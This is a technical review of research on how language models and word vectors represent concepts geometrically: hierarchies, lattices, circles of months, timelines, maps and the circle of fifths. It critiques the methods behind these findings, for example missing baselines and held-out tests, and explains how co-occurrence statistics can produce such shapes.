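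For the noun hierarchy, the cosine between each parent and the step to its child was also close to 0, as predicted. The results for Llama-3-8B were similar. In another test, adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" changed the score differences between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, but those between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. Each change is a dot product of vectors in the table and is the same for every text, so this test isn't an experiment on the model's behaviour. Park and colleagues also estimated these directions from all the words, including the ones they then measured, so the figures don't come from a held-out test.

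#### Feelings and nonsense

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reran the original code on categories that should not behave like a hierarchy. One set contained emotions, and another contained nonsense groups, such as one that included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". Joy appeared perpendicular to sadness, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. The nonsense groups also produced right angles and simplices.

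In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a longer version for the ICLR 2025 conference, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) found the same shapes after replacing Gemma's unembedding table with a random, untrained one. They attribute the shapes to high dimensions and whitening, and conclude that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

Their argument is clearest in a language with six tokens, a to f, in a space with at least six dimensions. There, they argue, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. Now invent a concept "blegg" that covers a, b and c, and a narrower concept "lant" that covers only a. If each concept's vector is the average of its tokens, then

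blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Their dot product is 1/3, and so is the squared length of blegg. The step from blegg to lant is therefore perpendicular to blegg, even though both concepts are meaningless. Golechha and colleagues add the token vectors instead of averaging them, which makes the dot product of blegg and the step −2. Averaging makes it 0 and fits Park and colleagues' definition. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. The critics argue that the relations would still hold approximately, with errors of around 1/√2048 = 0.02.

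#### The reply

In a comment on the first post, Kiho Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a new version of the paper that included them. He also objected that the plot of joy and sadness did not use a vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists, their cosine similarity was 0.22, about ten times the spread expected by chance. The vectors are therefore not at a right angle, which makes sense if they share a component for emotion. The critics reported that Park and his co-authors also see no reason to expect the two vectors to be opposites, since some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, but said they were still worried about what this means for steering a model from one emotion to the other.

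The new baselines address the objection that high dimensions alone would make a parent vector perpendicular to the step from parent to child. That step is the child minus the parent, so if the two were unrelated vectors of equal length, its cosine with the parent would be −0.71. Park and colleagues tried random parents and found cosines far from 0. High dimensions do make some of their other relations likely by default, such as the right angle between "animal" and the step from "mammal" to "bird".

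This reply doesn't answer the bleggs example, which depends on the child's words being a subset of the parent's. Park and colleagues found this effect when they shuffled the unembedding vectors but kept the word lists, and the right angles remained. They therefore drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. The cosines stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

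The cosine of −0.2 reported for the shuffled data is close to what the split alone would produce. After the split, only about 70% of the words used for the child were also used for the parent. In the shuffled data, the other 30% are unrelated to the parent's vector and add about 0 to the dot product, so the child's dot product with the parent is about 30% smaller than the parent's with itself. For averages of unrelated vectors, the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference (child minus parent) is then −0.16 if the child has a quarter of the parent's words and −0.24 if it has half. With the real vectors, the dot product is not reduced in this way, because mammal words that were not used to estimate "animal" still resemble other animal words.

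The control confirms that the categories are real, but the right angles add little to the earlier held-out result, because they follow approximately if unseen mammal words have about the same value along the "animal" direction as the words used to find it. The right angles also depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to 0.

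Concepts that share a parent give better evidence for a hierarchy. The word lists for "mammal" and "bird" have few words in common, so overlap can't make their vectors similar. In Gemma, the vectors of such siblings have clearly positive cosine similarities, and the similarities across all the concepts follow the distances in WordNet. After shuffling, the siblings' vectors are almost perpendicular.

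The critics are right that finding a simplex is not evidence of anything, because four points in a space of 2,048 dimensions form a tetrahedron unless they happen to lie in a plane. The pictures also show the same words that were used to estimate the corners, and with about a hundred words per category and 2,048 coordinates, nearly any grouping will separate well. Park replied that in theory each category's words should gather at a corner, but acknowledged that in practice they are slightly dispersed. One reader repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and still got simplices, but the groups were closer to the centre than the animals were. Measuring that difference on held-out words would be a much better test than looking for simplices.

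#### A hierarchy from word counts

Even a real hierarchy could have a different cause from the one Park and colleagues proposed. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) started from the observation that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often. They built vectors from a simple formula in which co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. The right angles between parents and the steps to their children were nearly the same in these vectors as in Gemma's, but not when the parents were shuffled. The formula does not require "animal" to leave the odds between mammals and birds unchanged.

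Nava and Wyart also predicted that the leading principal components should separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They sampled up to 5,000 small trees of words for each starting concept and compared several components at a time, because similar splits can mix within a set of components. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma's unembeddings matched the prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels. Unlike the right angles, this result held with and without whitening.

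All of this concerns single tokens in the model's last table. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) point out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle a relation such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, and they study the intermediate layers instead.

### Concept lattices

Xiong (2026) makes a more ambitious claim in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*. Park and colleagues define a concept by the words that belong to it, while Xiong also uses attributes, following a branch of mathematics called formal concept analysis. This method starts from a table of which objects have which attributes. A concept is a set of objects paired with a set of attributes, where the objects are exactly those that have all the attributes in the set, and the attributes are exactly those that all the objects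 share.

Suppose the objects are an eagle that flies and hunts, a dove that only flies and a wolf that only hunts. The concepts are {eagle, dove} with "flies", {eagle, wolf} with "hunts", {eagle} with both, and all three animals with no shared attribute. They form a lattice, which means any two concepts have a most general concept below them, called their meet, and a most specific one above them, called their join. The meet of {eagle, dove} and {eagle, wolf} is {eagle}.

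In Xiong's proposal, each attribute is a direction in the model's space with a threshold. An object has the attribute if its vector lies far enough along the direction, and a concept is the region where several thresholds are met. The central theorem proves that these regions give a complete lattice. As the proof makes clear, any table of yes-or-no answers gives one, including a table made from random vectors, directions and thresholds. The theorem therefore can't be evidence about language models. That evidence would have to come from showing that the resulting lattice matches a meaningful one.

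Xiong tested this on animals, plants, foods, events and cognition in WordNet, using Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o generated the attributes and labeled which objects had them. The table below gives the range of F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, across the models and domains.

| Method | Recovering attributes | Recovering which concept includes which |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from linear discriminant analysis | 69.7 to 83.2 | 57.1 to 77.1 |
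| Averages | 50.1 to 68.4 | 50.6 to 66.7 |
| Random | 45.0 to 50.1 | 33.3 to 50.6 |

The fitted directions clearly recover something, but the claim that they beat the averages in every domain is slightly too strong. For plants in Mistral-7B, the averages scored 60.5 on inclusion and the fitted directions scored 57.1.

Xiong reports no controls with shuffled attributes, made-up attributes or an untrained model, which mattered most in the dispute over right angles. The random baseline shows that the task is not trivial, but it doesn't show that the attributes have to be meaningful. If arbitrary groups of animals recovered WordNet's hierarchy just as well, the success would come from general similarity between related words, with no need for a lattice of attributes. Holding out whole branches of WordNet would also help, because a direction fitted to some dog breeds would then have to work on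 birds. A language model supplied the labels, so some of the agreement may reflect associations that language models share rather than facts about animals.

The examples of meets support the simpler explanation. The top results for the meet of "dog" and "wolf" include "puppy", "terrier" and "beagle", none of which is a wolf. For "horse" and "zebra" they include "pony" and "stallion". These words are close to one or both of the inputs, whereas a true meet would contain only things that are both. Xiong also ranked the correct answers for 200 pairs in each domain, and the method did better than both random ranking and ranking by similarity to the average of the two words. This is some evidence for the operations, but a test with made-up attributes is still needed to show that the results depend on the lattice.

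### A checklist

1. Write down the expected shape, the items, the layer and the score before looking at the results. If the shape came from exploration, keep some items for one final test.
2. Fit on some items and score on others. Keep related items, such as towns in one country or prompts about one element, on the same side.
3. Shuffle the labels at least 999 times and repeat every later choice each time. Shuffle within groups if group membership alone could explain the score.
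4. Correct for every layer, map, prompt and preparation tried, including those that failed.
5. Run the same code on nonsense categories with the same sizes and overlaps as the real ones, and on an untrained model.
6. Measure angles, gaps and closed loops in the full space. Compare them with random pairs of real words and, for anything in sequence, with random walks.
7. Repeat the analysis with centring alone and in a second model, and report what changes.

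## Why word statistics produce circles, lines and maps

Researchers have found the circle of months in several models and with several methods, so it needs an explanation other than chance. Karkada and colleagues trace it, along with the timeline of years and the map of US states, to one property of ordinary text. How often two months, years or states appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in time or space. The shapes follow from this property by a fairly short calculation, at least for static word vectors.

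### From word counts to coordinates

Let Pᵢ be the probability that a word picked from the text is word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that a pair of nearby words is i and j. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this with a table they call the normalised co-occurrence matrix, M*, which has one entry for every pair of words:

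M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

A pair that occurs exactly as often as chance predicts gets 0. A pair that occurs three times as often gets (3 − 1)/½(3 + 1) = 1, and a pair that occurs a third as often gets −1. Every entry lies between −2 and 2, so a few extreme pairs can't dominate a fit to M*. For pairs fairly close to chance, M* is almost the same as the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ, an older measure called pointwise mutual information. At 1.5 times chance, M* is 0.400 and the logarithm is 0.405, but at ten times chance they are 1.64 and 2.30.

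Word2vec adjusts its vectors as it processes text, without ever computing this table. But Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that its objective amounts to fitting the dot products of the vectors to the pointwise mutual information. In 2025, Karkada, Simon and others showed that the training is approximately equivalent to choosing the vectors that minimize the total squared error between wᵢ · wⱼ and M*ᵢⱼ.

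Linear algebra supplies the best solution to that problem. An eigenvector of a table is a list of numbers, here one per word, that keeps its pattern when multiplied by the table and changes only in size. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue, λ. The best vectors with d dimensions use the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the μth coordinate of word i is

√λ_μ × (entry i of eigenvector μ),

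with each eigenvector scaled to length 1. Every eigenvector therefore gives all the words one coordinate each, and its eigenvalue determines how widely they spread along it.

If the vectors have enough dimensions, their dot products reproduce M* exactly. The arrangement of the months then depends only on the months' 12 × 12 block of M*, and their principal components are the eigenvectors of this block once it is centred.

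### Four seasons

Suppose M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In terms of counts, neighbouring seasons appear together 1.5 times as often as chance predicts, and opposite seasons 1.1 times. With the seasons in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the eigenvectors have these patterns:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
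| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

The first pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so centring removes it. The second has length √2, which makes winter's coordinate √0.9/√2 = 0.67 and summer's −0.67. The third does the same for spring and autumn. The last has length 2 and gives coordinates of ±√0.3/2 = ±0.27. The centred vectors are

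winter (0.67, 0, 0.27), spring (0, 0.67, −0.27), summer (−0.67, 0, 0.27), autumn (0, −0.67, −0.27).

The seasons lie on a circle of radius 0.67 in the first two coordinates, in calendar order and a quarter-turn apart. The third coordinate is higher for winter and summer than for spring and autumn, which bends the circle into the shape of a saddle's edge. An analyst who plotted only the first two coordinates would see a flat circle.

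### From seasons to months

The same thing happens for any number of evenly spaced words on a cycle. Write C(a) for the value of M* between two words that are a steps apart, and try a wave, cos(kx), as the eigenvector, where x is a word's position and k is the frequency. Multiplying the table by this wave gives, at position x, the sum over all steps a of C(a) cos(kx + ka). Expanding the cosine produces two sums. The one with sin(ka) cancels, because C is the same forwards and backwards, and what remains is

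[sum over a of C(a) cos(ka)] × cos(kx).

This is the original wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector and the constant is its eigenvalue. The same argument gives sin(kx) the same eigenvalue, which is why the waves come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. For the seasons, one turn per year means k = 90° per step, and the formula gives 1 + 0 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.9, as before.

Twelve months have five such pairs, with one to five turns per year, plus a constant and an alternating pattern. Each pair places the months on its own circle, and the full arrangement combines these circles. The one-turn circle stands out because its eigenvalues are the largest, which happens when co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the interval between months. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decay fits the months well. If the decay length were half a year, the two-turn circle would be 52%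 as wide as the one-turn circle, and the three-turn circle 35%.

In three dimensions, the months therefore form a saddle like the one for the seasons. Other researchers had already noticed this shape in language models and named it after Pringles crisps. Karkada and colleagues also treated each of the 365 calendar dates, such as "January 1", as a single word. Plotting one component against another gave Lissajous curves, the looping figures that two waves trace when plotted against each other.

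### Timelines and maps

Historical years don't wrap around, so 1700 and 2020 are far apart and the calculation has to deal with the two ends. With an exponential decay it still has an exact solution in the limit of many closely spaced years. The coordinates are again sines and cosines, with a constant subtracted from each cosine, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers. If positions run from −1 to 1 and σ is the decay length, the sine waves must satisfy

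tan k = −σk,

and a similar condition holds for the cosines. With σ = 1, the first three components complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 waves over the whole period, with amplitudes in the proportions 0.63, 0.41 and 0.28.

The first component roughly orders the years from early to late, and the second separates the middle of the period from both ends. Plotted together, they form an open arch. The later components add ever smaller waves, the "ripples" that other researchers had seen in language models' representations of numbers and years. Random walks also produce an arch, so the arch alone shows only that nearby years have similar vectors.

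On a map, the waves can run in any direction. The slowest ones dominate again, so in a country wider than it is tall, the leading component typically runs from west to east. The formulas require places on a regular grid, and US states don't form one. Karkada and colleagues therefore built a table for the 48 contiguous states in which similarity depends only on distance, 10 × exp(−distance/20) with distances in degrees, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. They chose the 10 and the 20 by eye, but say that the patterns hardly depend on these values.

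Karkada and colleagues also calculated that the embedding of a grid with edges reproduces the middle faithfully but distorts the edges. Earlier researchers had seen the same distortion when they gave language models prompts containing random walks on a grid. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the models compute something like co-occurrence statistics from the prompt, though they did not test this.

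### Why a linear probe can read the coordinates

A linear probe can only add up the model's coordinates with fixed weights, and it may seem odd that sums of waves should give a date. But a straight line is itself a sum of waves. Between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The first sine accounts for 61% of the variance of x, the first three for 83% and the first ten for 94%. A probe whose inputs include those sines can reach the same R² by using the weights in the formula.

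These figures are for a cycle, where the date has to jump back at the end of the year. The date is easier to recover from an open timeline. If decay is slow, the timeline's first component is close to half a sine wave, from trough to peak. This curve is nearly straight, so the first component alone accounts for 98.6% of the variance in the date.

For evenly spaced words on a cyclic grid, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best probe falls at least as fast as 1/r in one dimension and 1/√r in two, where r is the number of components the probe uses. Halving this bound takes about twice as many components in one dimension and four times as many in two. The proof requires the slow waves to have the largest eigenvalues.

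They checked this with word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they trained probes on 60 of the years and tested them on 60 others. The training error fell at about the predicted rate as they added components. With 60 components, the probe could fit its 60 training years perfectly, and the error on the test years peaked, as expected from overfitting. A well-chosen ridge penalty removed the peak.

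A few slow waves are enough to put places and dates in rough order. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that probes needed fewer components to rank items correctly than to predict their values. It also means that a probe could read coordinates from a model that has never computed a latitude. It would be enough for texts to mention nearby places alongside similar words, which would give those places similar vectors.

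### How well real text and models fit

The explanation depends on real text having the symmetry, so Karkada and colleagues measured M* on English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words and the 25,000 most frequent words. They counted words up to 16 apart as neighbours and gave closer pairs more weight. Each entry in the month block depends mostly on the interval between the two months. The entries follow the exponential curve closely, except where a month is paired with itself. The deviation there adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it can change the relative sizes of the circles but not their shape or order.

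Historical years fit the predictions less neatly. The predicted curves are smooth, but the curves from the actual word vectors have kinks at the two World Wars. So many articles discuss the war years that these years are not interchangeable with their neighbours, which breaks the symmetry.

The theory also assumes, for convenience, that M* has no negative eigenvalues, although the real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues prove a version without this assumption but use the simpler version for most of their predictions. They say the simpler version typically gets the overall size of the coordinates wrong but their relative sizes and frequencies right.

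The word vectors were calculated directly from M*, without running word2vec. The match between theory and vectors therefore tests whether text has the assumed symmetry, while the claim about word2vec itself depends on the 2025 result.

For larger models, they took vectors for months, years and states from Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". For the states they also used EmbeddingGemma, a text-embedding model. The months formed a circle, the years a curve and the states slowly varying patterns, all much like the theoretical ones. The comparison relies mainly on side-by-side plots, so it shows a resemblance but doesn't measure how close it is.

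Some differences between the vectors came from how the tokeniser splits text, not from time or space. Gemma splits a year into separate digits, which gave 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar vectors. Its strongest component for the states separated out names with two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia, instead of showing location, and Karkada and colleagues left that component out of the map plots.

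### Deleting the direct evidence

The circle survived when Karkada and colleagues erased the month block of M*, so it can't depend only on that block. Their abstract describes the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but they actually replaced the co-occurrence of every pair of months with the value expected by chance, which sets all 144 entries of the block to zero. This is a little milder than deleting whole sentences, which would also have removed evidence linking those months to the other words in them.

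In the idealised theory, vectors with enough dimensions would reproduce the zeros exactly and the circle would disappear. Karkada and colleagues used 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, so the vectors could keep only the strongest patterns in the table. The dot products between the resulting month vectors closely matched the erased co-occurrences.

Their explanation is that the time of year affects many words besides the months, such as "ski" and "beach". Suppose each seasonal word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is its average frequency multiplied by 1 + g(t − tᵢ), where g is highest at zero. If the time of year is the only thing connecting two words, averaging over the year gives

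Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K(Δ) is the average over the year of g(u) × g(u + Δ). Co-occurrence then depends only on the time between the two words' peaks. The symmetry no longer has to be assumed, because it follows from a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many words in the same way.

An invented example shows why the circle is so hard to remove. Suppose each word's frequency follows a cosine wave over the year, rising and falling 80% above and below its average. Then K(Δ) is 0.32 times the cosine of the time difference, so words that peak at the same time appear together 1.32 times as often as chance predicts, and words that peak half a year apart 0.68 times as often. For N seasonal words spread evenly over the year, the two eigenvalues that correspond to the circle are about 0.16N each. With 1,000 words they are 160, whereas the month block alone contributes 0.16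 × 12 = 1.9. Erasing the block changes the pattern by only about 1%, because a month's position is in effect an average over its relations with 1,000 words, and the erasure removes just twelve of those relations.

Karkada and colleagues tested this account with much smaller tables, still erasing the month block. Ten seasonal helper words were enough to put the twelve months in the right order, but the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. A hundred seasonal words gave a very good reconstruction, and the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of helper words.

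The seasonal words were chosen by scoring the vocabulary on its similarity to the month vectors, using the known order of the months. The small tables therefore show that seasonal words are sufficient to produce the circle once they have been picked out. The experiment with the whole vocabulary is better evidence that ordinary text supplies the circle indirectly, because it didn't select words this way.

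Real words also differ in many ways unrelated to season. Karkada and colleagues extend the calculation to words that have a season and several yes-or-no properties, such as whether they are plural. If the season and the other properties affect co-occurrence independently, each has its own set of directions, perpendicular to the others, and the seasonal circle is unchanged.

### Parallelograms from yes-or-no properties

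The yes-or-no part comes from an earlier explanation of word analogies. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of properties, such as royal or not and male or not. Each property multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by one factor if they match on it and by another if they differ.

Suppose the factors are 1.5 for a match and 0.5 for a mismatch. King and queen match on royalty but not on sex, so they appear together 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as often as chance predicts. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per property, and each property becomes a coordinate of its own. After centring, the vectors are

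king (0.74, 0.74), queen (0.74, −0.74), man (−0.74, 0.74), woman (−0.74, −0.74).

King − man + woman then equals queen exactly. Without the logarithm, the vectors would have a third coordinate for the combination of the two properties, equal to 0.5 for king and woman and −0.5 for queen and man. King − man + woman would be 1.5 in that coordinate, far from queen's −0.5.

On Wikipedia, too, vectors built from logarithms solved more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios. The logarithmic version's accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added, whereas in the theory, adding dimensions to the raw version eventually distorts the parallelograms. Korchinski and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it is the nearest word in the entire vocabulary, which implies that they don't exclude the words in the question.

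The model also withstands random noise and the removal of most words. Removing the word pairs that make up an analogy doesn't destroy the parallelogram, because many other words have the same properties. The months' circle survives for much the same reason.

### Other symmetries, and Bach's chords

Shifting the calendar by a month is one kind of symmetry. Storan and colleagues consider any set of moves that rearranges a family of words without changing its co-occurrence table. Mathematicians call such a set a group if its moves can be combined and undone.

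If a pattern is an eigenvector of the table, applying one of the moves to it gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, because the move leaves the table unchanged. Shifting the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) by one season gives (0, 1, 0, −1), which is why those two had the same eigenvalue and together made a circle. Shifting (1, −1, 1, −1) only reverses its sign, so it doesn't produce a second independent pattern.

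Storan and colleagues prove that the group alone determines which basic patterns are possible. The text determines the size of each pattern, and therefore which ones remain when the vectors have few dimensions. For a cycle, the patterns are the waves derived above, and for a sphere, they are waves on its surface. Storan and colleagues use the waves on a sphere to reinterpret the star sphere in language models.

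The first test of the theory used the months and 17 million words of Wikipedia. Replacing every entry of the month block with the average for all pairs of months the same interval apart kept 87% of the variance, so the symmetry holds well but not perfectly. The predicted circles were then rotated onto the first four principal components. The cosine similarity between each month's predicted and actual position averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the months were shuffled. The shuffled score is well above zero because the rotation can make even a wrong order fit somewhat. Consecutive months were typically 31° apart on the first circle and 66° apart on the second, where the theory predicts 30° and 60°.

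The word "may" occurred about six times as often as the other months, so Storan and colleagues kept it only where it stood next to another month or had numbers around it in certain positions. This rule might slightly favour the expected result by keeping uses of "may" beside other months, but the average without it was still 0.90.

Their new case is music. They extracted about 24,000 chords from 371 Bach chorales and studied the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords on each of the twelve notes. Transposition moves every chord up by the same number of semitones. Inversion mirrors the notes and turns major chords into minor ones. If neither operation changes how often pairs of chords occur near each other, then that frequency depends only on the relation between the two chords.

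| Assumed symmetry | Free numbers | Share of variance in the table (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1 |
| Transposition | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| Another standard group from music theory | 19 | 0.442 |

Adding inversion removes seven free parameters, leaving 19, and barely worsens the fit. A different symmetry that also leaves 19 fits far worse. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 0.822. The symmetry assumption also helped predict the arrangement of chords in unseen chorales. With only 12 chorales to learn from, it did better than any alternative tested, and the raw table needed about 50 to do as well.

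In the first two components, the major chords lie on one circle and the minor chords on another of the same radius, interleaved with it. Raising a chord by a semitone moves it 150° around its circle. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours on their circle. This is the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to organise keys. An earlier study had found it in vectors learned from about 89,000 popular songs. In the first two components, the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. The similarity for the actual chords fell to 0.94 and 0.80 in the next two pairs.

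Storan and colleagues say that their result "derives" the circle of fifths, but the derivation depends on both the theory and the chord counts. The symmetry alone would equally allow a circle in semitone order, with steps of 30°. The chords fall in order of fifths because of which chords Bach puts near each other.

They also found the circle in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled chords. This is weaker evidence than the chorales provide, because they chose the layer based on how strongly it showed the expected pattern and estimated the symmetric table from the model's own vectors.

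### Where the explanation stops

Storan and colleagues acknowledge that most families of words have no such symmetry. Shifting any month forward gives another month, but kitchen utensils and professions have no comparable shift. Hierarchies such as dog, mammal and animal needed a separate explanation, which Nava and Wyart based on distances in a tree. Even when a family has a natural symmetry, the word statistics may not follow it. The World Wars distort the timeline, and famous places may well distort maps in the same way.

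The larger gap is between word vectors and transformers. All the proofs concern vectors fitted to a table of word pairs, whereas a language model processes whole passages and changes its vectors from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complicated ones, so the later layers might build on a layout that is already there. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) offers some further support. It analyzes a simplified form of next-token prediction in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics. But the theory doesn't cover how Gemma moves the vector for "May" back into the circle of months once the sentence makes it clear that the word means the month.

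The deletion experiment, the best evidence about causes, also used only word vectors. A language model can also learn the order of the months from other sources, such as lists and calendars, and these could produce the same circle. The resemblance between Gemma's vectors and the predicted curves makes word statistics the simplest explanation, but we can't tell from it how much each source contributed.

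## Comparing with simpler word vectors and with other models

A map of cities in a language model could come from the statistics of the training text, from the computation in the model's layers, or from an accident of one training run. Repeating the analysis on static word vectors shows whether the map appears without those layers, and repeating it on other models shows whether it depends on a single run.

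### The same probes on static vectors

In 2009, before large language models existed, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from word co-occurrences. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 no better than word2vec at predicting the coordinates of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark cited the 2021 study but objected that it covered only small models and a few hundred cities. They didn't test static vectors such as word2vec's on their own, much larger datasets.

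*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested static word vectors on two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, the 39,585 places around the world and the 37,539 historical figures. It used the same probes and the same split into training and test names as the original study, and averaged the static vectors of the words in each name. The table gives R² on the test names, alongside Gurnee and Tegmark's published scores for Llama-2.

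| Vectors | Coordinates of places | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| word2vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

To find what information the probes could be using, Barenholtz looked for the words whose GloVe vectors are most similar to those of eastern, western or southern place names. British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" are similar to eastern names, "ucla" and "purdue" to western ones, and "dengue" and "mozambican" to southern ones. A single word's similarity to the place names correlated with their latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of these words gives a latitude or longitude.

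Llama-2 still does much better, and most of the gain comes from its layers. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2-7B's token embeddings over each name, R² was 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as for static vectors. The larger number of coordinates in Llama-2's vectors is not the only reason for the gain either, since cutting them down to 300 principal components, the size of the static vectors, barely lowered the scores.

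### Countries and centuries

Barenholtz argues that the layers mostly improve coarse sorting. An "oracle" that predicts each place's coordinates from the average for its true country has an R² of 0.96, higher than any of the models. The probes do poorly within countries. When each country's average is subtracted from both the predictions and the true values, the correlation between them is 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with Llama-2-7B, and 0.06 and 0.05 with GloVe. A similar oracle for centuries has an R² of 1.00 on year of death, and no within-century correlation in the main comparison exceeds 0.12.

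The result for centuries means less than it seems to. A century is a rounded year of death, so that oracle starts with most of the answer. A probe that is typically wrong by about a hundred years also can't order people within a century, even if the model has a perfectly smooth timeline. One can calculate how much order to expect from a well-calibrated probe whose errors ignore the boundaries between groups. If w is the share of the variance that lies within groups, the expected correlation is

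√(wR² / (wR² + 1 − R²)).

Barenholtz's figures imply that w is 0.004 for centuries and 0.04 for latitude within countries.

| Vectors | Within centuries: expected | Observed | Latitude within countries: expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

For dates, the observed values match what a single blurred timeline would give, so they are not evidence that the models sort people into centuries. For latitude, all three fall well below what a uniformly blurred map would give, which supports Barenholtz's view that the probes rely heavily on country.

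But some of that reliance comes from the probe. Barenholtz removed everything from Llama-2-7B's vectors that a linear map could predict from country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's overall R² was almost zero, but this would happen even if the vectors encoded a real map, because nearly all the variance in coordinates lies between countries. Its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, so the vectors contain more local geography than the original probe extracted. Local detail barely improves the fit of a probe trained on the whole world, so the probe gives it little weight. Gurnee and Tegmark's separate probe for US places did find detail within one country, although information about which state a place is in could account for much of that.

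### Whole continents left out

Barenholtz also ran the harder test that Gurnee and Tegmark did not, leaving out each of five continents in turn. Every kind of vector failed this test. The pooled R² for Llama-2-7B was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and for GloVe it was −0.52 and −0.89. A negative score is less bad here than usual, because leaving out a continent moves the average away from it, so guessing the average of the remaining continents would also score below zero.

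With Asia left out of its training data, Llama-2-7B's probe was typically wrong by only 6.5 degrees of latitude. With Oceania left out, it was typically wrong by 148 degrees of longitude, even though the training data included Asian places at similar longitudes. English place names in Australia and New Zealand may have pulled the predictions towards Britain and America. The failure is good evidence that the model doesn't have a single set of world coordinates that a linear probe can learn from four continents and apply to the fifth. It doesn't rule out regional maps, or the nearby reference points that Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured.

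The results for dates were slightly better. With blocks of several centuries left out, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, but negative for all the static vectors.

### One static vector per place

Averaging word vectors is a crude way to represent a name because it gives two places called Perth the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word. Training fits an article's vector to the words around links to it and to the articles it shares links with. The next table covers only the 89% of places and 63% of historical figures that have an article vector.

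| Vectors | R², latitude and longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61, 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors close most of the gap in R². Barenholtz says that they match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates, and their R² does match, but Pythia's median error is half as large. Since R² depends on squared errors, placing a few locations on the wrong side of the globe can offset smaller errors everywhere else.

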